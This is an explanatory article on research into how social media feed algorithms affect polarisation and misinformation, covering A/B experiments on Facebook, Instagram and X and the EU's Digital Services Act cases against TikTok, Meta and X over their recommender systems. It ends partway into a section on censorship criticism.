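The best evidence of how feeds affect their readers, on X and on other platforms, comes from A/B tests that researchers design and publish. X's published weights don't show these effects. The tests can also measure outcomes that companies seldom report, such as political opinions.

These experiments all took place in the United States, and most measure affective polarisation, or hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters. Participants typically rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

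### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to run experiments designed jointly by its researchers and 17 outside academics. The researchers recruited volunteers through invitations in the feed, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Of the Facebook users who saw an invitation, 1.3% agreed to take part. These volunteers used Facebook far more than average, so the researchers weighted the results to reflect the wider population.

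*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the best-known alternative to engagement ranking, a feed that shows the newest posts first. Some participants got this feed for three months while the others kept the usual ranking. The experiment had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works.

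The chronological feed greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms. On Facebook it also cut uncivil content by almost half, but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% and the share from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, while the share from moderate and mixed sources rose. Guess and colleagues nevertheless found no significant effect on affective polarisation, disagreement about issues or political knowledge.

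A companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. They saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Judging by Iyer's figures, they also spent about 5% less time on Facebook. Polarisation did not change. Participants knew less about recent news, though this may not hold for all users. Reshares spread both reliable and unreliable news, so removing them reduces both.

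The project's other experiments also found no change in attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, describes an experiment with 23,377 users. Cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of them had no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports no measurable effect on polarisation or political knowledge after six weeks without political advertisements, in an experiment with 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users.

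In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 16,000 users and, for half of them, removed posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, explains in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a typical Facebook user saw each day. It also left in place any misleading source that the fact-checkers had missed. Researchers have estimated the size of that gap only for COVID vaccines, where misleading posts that nobody flagged had about 46 times the total impact of the flagged ones.

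### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

While Guess and colleagues were running their experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes, which it called "break glass" measures, to the ordinary Facebook feed. They were meant to slow the spread of viral content and increase the moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. The 2023 paper did not report them, although they altered the feed it used for comparison.

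Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. After election day on 3 November, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that a considerable part of this difference may have come from the emergency measures, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation as much.

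If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was about 59. Without a 24% cut, it would have been about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), so by this rough calculation the ranking would have reduced untrustworthy content by 22% instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the emergency changes could have affected only a little over half of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge in false claims about the election could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

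Guess and colleagues replied in a letter that *Science* published alongside the criticism, according to Courthouse News. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that the results might have been different if the comparison had used another ranking system. This is a good defence of the narrow finding about the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but a weaker defence of the paper's broader suggestion that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarisation, since the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked one.

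The dispute exposed a weakness in research that depends on a platform's cooperation. Guess and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its ranking, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed while it knows researchers are watching. They have no evidence that Meta did so, and the election gave it an obvious reason to change its ranking anyway. Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, said the studies were rigorous but that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, an arrangement he called "independence by permission".

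### Engagement, chronological order and what users say they want

Other researchers have worked without a platform's permission. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed them in random order and asked the person about each one. They did not assign people to different feeds.

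The tweets picked by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread among the chronological tweets). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each, and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them, by 0.17. When asked which tweets they wanted to see, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices overall, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service, so it kept them there while showing them political tweets they said they wanted less than the chronological ones.

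Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed by re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets according to those answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore reduce only the attacks people see on their own side.

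A small change to the ranking solved much of this problem. Many tweets had the same score because people could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When Milli and colleagues broke these ties by putting less hostile tweets first instead of choosing at random, the feed contained far less hostility and no extra content from the reader's own side. However, they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which came from the engagement ranking. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side.

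### How a browser extension reorders a live feed

Simulated feeds can't show how people react when their feed is ranked differently for weeks. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, explains how researchers can change a real feed with a browser extension, a small program that a volunteer installs. This method doesn't require the platform's cooperation or a legal right to its data.

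*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that used this method on X. *Science* published the study in 2025. When a participant opened the feed, X sent the browser a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepted the batch before it appeared on the screen and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a small language model picked out the political posts, and a larger one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored them for hostility. The server reordered the batch and sent it back, which added about three seconds when the feed first opened. The control group's posts also went to the server but came back in their original order, so both groups had the same delay.

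To score a post for a value, the model needs a definition it can apply. Jia, Lam and colleagues, in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), had proposed taking such definitions from survey measures that social scientists already use. Piccardi and colleagues gave the model definitions of eight attitudes that earlier researchers had identified as threats to democracy, and asked it whether the post expressed each one.

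Suppose someone writes: "Their party lies about every jobs figure. They disgust me, I'd never have one round for dinner, and any senator who makes a deal with them should resign." The model might answer as follows.

| Attitude | Meaning | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | Yes |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Giving up democratic principles to help one's party | No |
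| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side | No |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Ignoring democratic practices to get one's own side elected | No |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to working with the other party | Yes |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | No |
| Social distance | Avoiding personal contact with the other side | Yes |
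| Biased evaluation of facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other side | Yes |

Each "yes" counts as one point, and the server demotes any post with at least four. The size of the demotion depends on the post's position and score:

places moved down = position × score × 10

If this post were third in the feed, it would move down by 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so most people would never reach it. Without the remark about dinner, the post would probably score three and stay where it was.

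The definition contains several value judgements. All eight attitudes count equally, so a post that the model marks only for violence and animosity keeps its place, although the attitudes tend to occur together. The instructions for the last attitude also cover posts that discuss a controversial issue from a particular political stance, which includes a lot of ordinary campaigning. The wording applies equally to both parties, but before the experiment the model classified 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, against 29% in Democrats' feeds.

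### A week with fewer hostile posts

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use before the ranking changed. It was completed by 1,256 people. In one part, with 727 people, the extension demoted hostile posts for the treatment group, which then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other part, with 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning.

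A day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. In short surveys within the feed, anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 points with more. The effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

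These opposite changes had opposite results, which is good evidence that hostile posts caused the difference. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect from the extension, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But Piccardi and colleagues didn't test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that one survey.

There was also no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, but this is only weak evidence that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing engagement. The treatment group that saw fewer hostile posts averaged 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in its control group. The study was small enough that this gap could be chance, but a 10% loss of time spent would matter a great deal to a company.

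### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's existing ranking algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the "For You" feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

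Switching the algorithm on changed people's political opinions. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who were moved were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. A combined index of these attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, although that comparison included about three times as many people. Affective polarisation did not change in either comparison.

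The researchers also found that posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, which would have affected them even after they switched it off. Their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

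This may explain why switching the algorithm off did nothing. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows accounts it recommended, and those accounts also fill the chronological feed. Another possible explanation is that people had originally chosen their own feeds, and the minority who picked chronological order may react differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues could adjust for age or education but not for personality. The effect also seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

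### Five alternative rankings over six months

The largest of the independent experiments compared several new objectives. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to submit rankings designed to improve relations between groups. They tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. A browser extension changed all three feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. The table gives each ranking's effect on an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations.

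| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Promotes posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and demotes insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defy expectations | Not significant |
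| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds stories from 95 credible outlets with varied leanings, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, because people felt warmer towards their opponents and cooler towards their own side. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of that growth.

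The evidence for the effect is moderately strong. The result is significant only at the 5% level, and the researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, so one such result would not be very convincing alone. But the estimates for all five rankings are in the same direction and similar in size to the effect Piccardi and colleagues found with a different ranking. The rankings had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or, surprisingly, knowledge of the news, which "Add News" was meant to increase.

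The new rankings reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a ranking can be better for society without being worse for business. Their result supports this for X, whose existing ranking evidently did not maximise time spent on desktop computers, but Facebook would have to accept a small loss.

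Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The decline came mainly from the "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" rankings, which lowered reported experience by 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations. News can be upsetting, and these rankings may have displaced posts that people valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones is the most promising of the five, because it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in user experience. It uses classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped fund that part of the experiment.

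### Why the results differ

Short exposure is a common but incomplete explanation for the null results on Facebook and Instagram. Three months may be too little to change attitudes that people have held for decades, but Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after one week.

The type of change made to the feed seems to matter more. Piccardi and colleagues demoted a mean of 85 hostile posts per person per day (median 22) and recruited only people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed about three posts a day. A chronological feed alters far more of what people see, but the changes could offset each other. On Facebook it reduced incivility and increased untrustworthy content, so one or both may still matter despite the lack of an overall effect.

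Experiments also reorder a limited pool of posts. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts that people may have found through the algorithm, as on X. Participants' friends still use the ranked feed, which influences what they share. A browser extension usually works with posts the platform has already selected, and it can't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

Some effects would appear only if everyone's feed changed, because an experiment on a few thousand people gives politicians and publishers no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues therefore expect larger reductions in polarisation from a platform-wide change. This is plausible but untested, and people might also learn to write hostile posts that the classifier rates as compassionate.

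Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Opinions about a current court case or a war are less settled than feelings about the parties, which change slowly. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only affective polarisation, they would have found no political effect of X's algorithm.

### What an A/B test cannot settle

Researchers' choice of what to measure reflects a view of what matters. Stray and colleagues measured hostility between parties because they want political conflict to be constructive, but don't want to eliminate it. They acknowledge that other scholars have found only limited evidence that such hostility leads people to support violence or undemocratic practices. Someone who thinks that anger at the other party is justified, or that it gets people to vote, could accept all their results and still oppose the ranking.

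An experiment also can't determine how to trade one outcome against another. "Add News" made people a little less hostile and their time online a little less pleasant. Removing reshares reduced both misinformation and people's knowledge of the news. More precise estimates would not settle how much unpleasantness to accept for a given fall in hostility, just as they would not settle the weights in a ranking formula.

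One response is to let each user decide which values shape their feed. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that uses language models to re-rank a feed according to 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. This gives users far more choice than a "not interested" button, though somebody still has to define the values for the model. Letting users decide also works better for some values than for others, because some choices affect other people. A user who wants more useful posts bears most of the consequences, but a user who asks for fewer attacks on their own side, and keeps the attacks on everyone else, may become more hostile to people who had no say in the choice.

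## The European Union's cases against TikTok, Meta and X

Researchers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could test new rankings on volunteers, but they couldn't make Facebook or X keep the ones that worked. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a change to a recommender and fine a platform that refuses. In 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta should make their recommenders depend less on engagement. These findings are provisional, so the companies can still respond and the Commission can still drop them.

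### What the Act requires

Almost every online platform with a recommender must describe it in its terms and conditions. Article 27, reproduced online in Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, requires the description to be in plain language and to cover the main parameters, including the most significant criteria for choosing what to show. The other duties in the table apply only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

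| Article | Duty | What outsiders can learn about the objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | Describe the recommender's main parameters and any options for changing them | Which kinds of signal matter most, but not necessarily their weights |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year and reduce them | Which harms the company accepts that its ranking might cause |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Whether an auditor thinks the company met its duties |
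| 38 | Offer at least one option not based on profiling | How the feed looks without a profile of the user |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Potentially, what the ranking does to users |

Systemic risks are large-scale harms, for example to elections, children or mental health, that stem from a service's design or use. Under Articles 34 and 35, a company must work out for itself how its recommender contributes to these risks, and then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The articles don't specify what the company should optimise for.

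A company that receives preliminary findings can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission may then accept binding commitments or adopt a formal decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025. Six per cent of that would be about $11 billion.

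| Company | Subject | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
| TikTok | Advertising transparency | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Minors' public accounts | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
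| Meta | Keeping out children under 13 | Preliminary findings, April 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| Meta | "Rabbit holes" | Investigation continuing, July 2026 |
| X | Blue checkmarks, advertisements and data access | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| X | Recommender | Investigation extended, January 2026 |

### TikTok's addictive design and minors' videos

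The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. It published preliminary findings on the app's design two years later, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The findings cover infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission believes that a constant supply of new videos shifts users into "autopilot mode" and can lead to compulsive use.

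The European Commission faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsion in its risk assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could presumably get both figures from the records it uses to measure engagement. A ranking that rewards viewing time counts an hour at night the same as an hour in the afternoon, unless someone decides to treat them differently.

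The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards too weak. Users can easily dismiss its screen-time tools, and its parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission suggested that TikTok introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and disable infinite scroll over time. It also asked TikTok to "adapt" its recommender, without saying how. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

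The July findings concern which videos TikTok may recommend. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission objected that TikTok can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts to any other user. It wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos in the For You feed and to show them by default only to people the minor has accepted. This would remove the videos before ranking begins, so TikTok could comply without changing its ranking weights.

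### How watching a video becomes a request for more

On 6 November 2026, the Commission argued in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the feed's ranking creates rabbit holes, in which people see more and more of the same kind of video. TikTok's system treats watching and liking as signs of interest. Someone who repeatedly watches videos about weight loss therefore gets more of them, even if they watch because the subject upsets them. The Commission fears harms including anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsening eating disorders, according to the Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026).

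*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Officials gave the example of "what I eat in a day" videos, which can look harmless one at a time. One official described chains of hundreds or thousands of similar videos. Removing individual videos can't solve this problem, because the harm comes from the sequence.

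Users can press "not interested", but the Commission found that this may not be enough, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the request. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a feed scores each video as

score = predicted seconds of viewing − 40 × chance of "not interested"

A diet video would hold a certain viewer for 25 seconds and a cooking video for 12, and each has a 2% chance that the viewer will press "not interested". They score 24.2 and 11.2. The viewer then presses the button on several diet videos, which raises the predicted chance for the diet video to 20%. Its score falls to 17, still far above the cooking video's, so the viewer sees no difference. The cooking video would rank first only if the weight on "not interested" were above about 72.

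According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission asked TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and regularly test the algorithm. Removing viewing time would change the recommender's objective more than anything the CRTC or the German broadcasting treaty requires, because it is the signal that videos under a minute long supply most often.

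The change might not have the intended effect, though. Few people use ranking controls, so without viewing time TikTok would know much less about everyone else. It might use likes and comments instead, but Facebook's experience after 2018 suggests that relying on comments is risky. Explicit preferences also wouldn't protect someone with an eating disorder who asks for diet videos. The change would mainly help people who watch things they don't want more of, and TikTok could run an A/B test to find out how many there are.

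### TikTok's attempts to break up the sequence

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that TikTok was already using "dispersion" models to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that its rules allow but that may become a problem when seen repeatedly. TikTok calls such material "Concentrated Content".

How well dispersion works depends on how much repetition it permits, and TikTok's 2025 risk report doesn't give the limit. If the limit were two videos on a theme in every ten, a teenager who watched 200 videos a day could still see 40 on that theme. The Commission concluded that dispersion does not reduce repetition enough and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

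TikTok has at times withheld these protections from some users. Martin cites an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that a control group of about 10% of users did not get the changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16, after watching a series of videos about sadness and suicide. That he was in the control group doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him.

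The case shows a drawback of the year-long holdout groups that Moehring and colleagues recommend, since the people in them go without the safeguard. This may be acceptable for a few weeks while nobody knows whether a measure helps. It is much harder to defend for a large group that includes children, once the company has good reason to think the measure protects them.

### The Commission's evidence and TikTok's reply

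Officials told journalists that they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible, since an investigator can see whether a feed repeats itself without knowing why. It is harder to attribute the repetition to viewing time, and the internal documents probably helped more with that than the videos did.

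The officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can examine the file, but other people can't judge whether the test accounts behaved like real users. Unrealistic test accounts are a common weakness of outside audits of YouTube. The number of videos also doesn't show how many people watch long sequences of them.

A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted the platform's architecture. This criticism is hard to assess without knowing which statements TikTok means. The spokesperson also said that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok could support this claim by publishing how many similar videos people get before and after they press "not interested".

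### Instagram and Facebook

The Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 16 May 2024 and published preliminary findings on 10 July 2026, similar to those against TikTok, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It argued that Meta had not properly assessed how personalised recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll encourage compulsive use. It also argued that Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as Reels and stories could lead to excessive use. As with TikTok, the Commission found that users could easily dismiss the time-management tools, including those Meta switches on by default for teenagers.

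The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The last demand is open to interpretation. Meta could say it already ranks videos partly by predicted survey answers, although the survey asks how likely people are to return for more. If the Commission doesn't define engagement, Meta could relabel part of its formula and claim to have complied.

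### X's fine and the inquiry into its recommender

The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) lists three grounds for the fine. X sold blue checkmarks without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, which misled other users. Its archive of advertisements lacked information such as who had paid for them. X also did not give researchers effective access to public data.

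None of these grounds concerns how X ranks posts, but researchers need the public data to test what its published weights do. The Commission's October 2025 findings against TikTok also concern access to public data.

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a second investigation, into X's use of Grok, the AI tool that people had used to make sexualised images of women and children. It also extended its existing inquiry into how X manages the risks of its recommender (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That inquiry now covers the effects of the Grok-based recommender, which X had adopted a few months earlier (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission may impose interim measures if X makes no significant changes, or accept commitments if X offers suitable ones.

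X published its weights in August 2026, so the Commission can now compare them with internal records. It can also ask for the trained model and the launch metrics, which readers of the public code don't have. The legal question is whether X assessed the risks of its new ranker and did enough about them. The weights alone wouldn't answer that, and publishing the formula is neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with the Act.

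### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

In the Netherlands, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom got a recommender changed faster than the Commission has. It objected that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order before the Dutch elections on 29 October.

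The court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025. It ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of a chronological or other non-profiled feed when the user moved to another section or reopened the app. Meta also had to make that choice easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page on Android, and in Reels on both services. Each day of non-compliance would cost Meta €100,000, up to a total of €5 million.

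Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, sets out the court's reasoning. Choosing a non-profiled feed is a deliberate act, and the judges did not accept that users reverse that choice by opening another part of the app. Having to choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. The court therefore found that Meta had breached Article 38 and the part of Article 27 that lets users select and modify their preferred option. It linked this to the freedom to gather information, which is especially important before an election.

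Meta argued that the order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri takes these arguments together as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply at all, but that goes too far, since lawyers often make alternative arguments that are inconsistent with each other. Meta's estimate was too long. A court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, and Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling, though technical problems delayed them until mid-March for about 4% of users.

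On appeal, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the Act, saying it would contest the point in full proceedings. It argued mainly that the case was no longer urgent. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) disagreed on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta could reach the old limit within 50 days, which the court considered too weak an incentive for such a rich company. Bits of Freedom had wanted €100 million. The court also ruled against the group on the menu design, finding that users would understand that a small downward arrow opened a menu with other feeds. Bits of Freedom had also complained that the non-profiled feed lacked useful functions, but the court didn't rule on this because the group had made no claim based on it.

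Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in May. It argues that such questions belong to the Commission and European regulators, not to national courts. Fabbri considers this argument legally unsound, but notes that the Commission has never given detailed guidance on what counts as a persistent and accessible choice. As a result, Dutch users got a more durable choice than people in the rest of the EU, although the same law applies to all of them.

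The order lets people leave the profiled feed and stay out of it, but doesn't change that feed's objective. Leaving also has drawbacks. In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, Facebook's chronological feed contained much more content from untrustworthy sources. Perhaps few people will use the option anyway. In August 2025, the Commission sought contractors to study, among other things, how often users switch to a non-profiled feed.

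It is much easier to check whether Meta is following this order than to check compliance with a demand about weights, because anyone with an account can close the app, reopen it and see which feed appears. Bits of Freedom wrote in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that it had never used Meta's platforms as much as in the preceding months, just to see whether the company was following the court's orders.

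### What risk reports and audits reveal

Very large platforms must publish their risk assessments and audit reports, but may leave out confidential information. According to Isola, TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 report that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules, and that recommenders may contribute to extended use.

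The report is much less informative about how TikTok judged the size of the risk. TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rated the severity medium-high and the probability likely. It rated the overall risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Readers can't tell how much of the risk comes from the recommender, or whether TikTok considers rabbit holes riskier for a 14-year-old than for an adult.

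TikTok supported the lower rating partly by citing how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removal figures can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, which doesn't show whether their feeds changed. A more useful report would give the distribution of sequence lengths, for example how many users saw more than 20 videos on one sensitive theme in a day, with and without dispersion.

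An audit may not fill this gap. The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion on whether the company met its duties. If a company accurately lists viewing time among its main parameters, an auditor could give a positive opinion on Article 27 even if viewing time outweighs everything else in the formula. Article 35 gives auditors more scope, because they have to consider whether safeguards are effective. To judge that, they need a standard for how much repetition is too much, and neither the Act nor TikTok's report contains one.

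The wider public record also covers risks more than objectives. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published its first annual report on systemic risks in November 2025. Pingen's summary describes recurring risks in four areas, from illegal content to mental well-being, and the measures companies use against them. Such a report can show that platforms adjust their recommenders to reduce harm, but not how much viewing time any of them gave up to do so.

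### Is the law too vague?

Julian Morgan argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the findings on addictive design have a weak legal basis. Authorities may impose penalties only under rules clear enough for people to foresee what they require. Articles 34 and 35 don't mention autoplay, infinite scroll or optimising for engagement, so Morgan doubts that Meta could have known from them that it had to turn autoplay off. The Commission could have explained this in guidelines, as it did for the protection of minors, but it has not issued any on addictive design.

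He suspects that the Commission wants a negotiation more than a judgment. The decision against X came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's For You feed would come around April 2028, and appeals could add years. Preliminary findings put immediate pressure on a company, which may offer changes to avoid a long dispute. A settlement would change the feeds of millions of people before any court had decided whether the Commission was entitled to ask for those changes.

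Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri offer some support for the Commission in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026). Article 34 lists serious harm to physical and mental well-being as a risk, and the Act's preamble refers to interface designs that may stimulate behavioural addictions. They concede that the Act doesn't define well-being. They propose looking for both a design that captures excessive attention, judged by time and exposure, and harm to users' autonomy, health or social participation.

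Morgan's objection is strong against the demand to switch off autoplay, but weaker against the findings on minors' accounts, which follow published guidelines. TikTok had described the risk of rabbit holes in its own report, so it can hardly say that it could not have foreseen it. But it could not have known how much dispersion would be enough. The Commission could fix this by publishing a measure of repetition and a limit, which would also let outsiders check whether a redesigned feed complies.

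### Is it censorship?

American politicians have instead criticized the Digital Services Act as censorship. According to HIIG, a German research institute, Vice-President JD Vance had the Act in mind when he warned Europe about digital censorship at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Members of Congress have since called the Act a "Foreign Censorship Threat".

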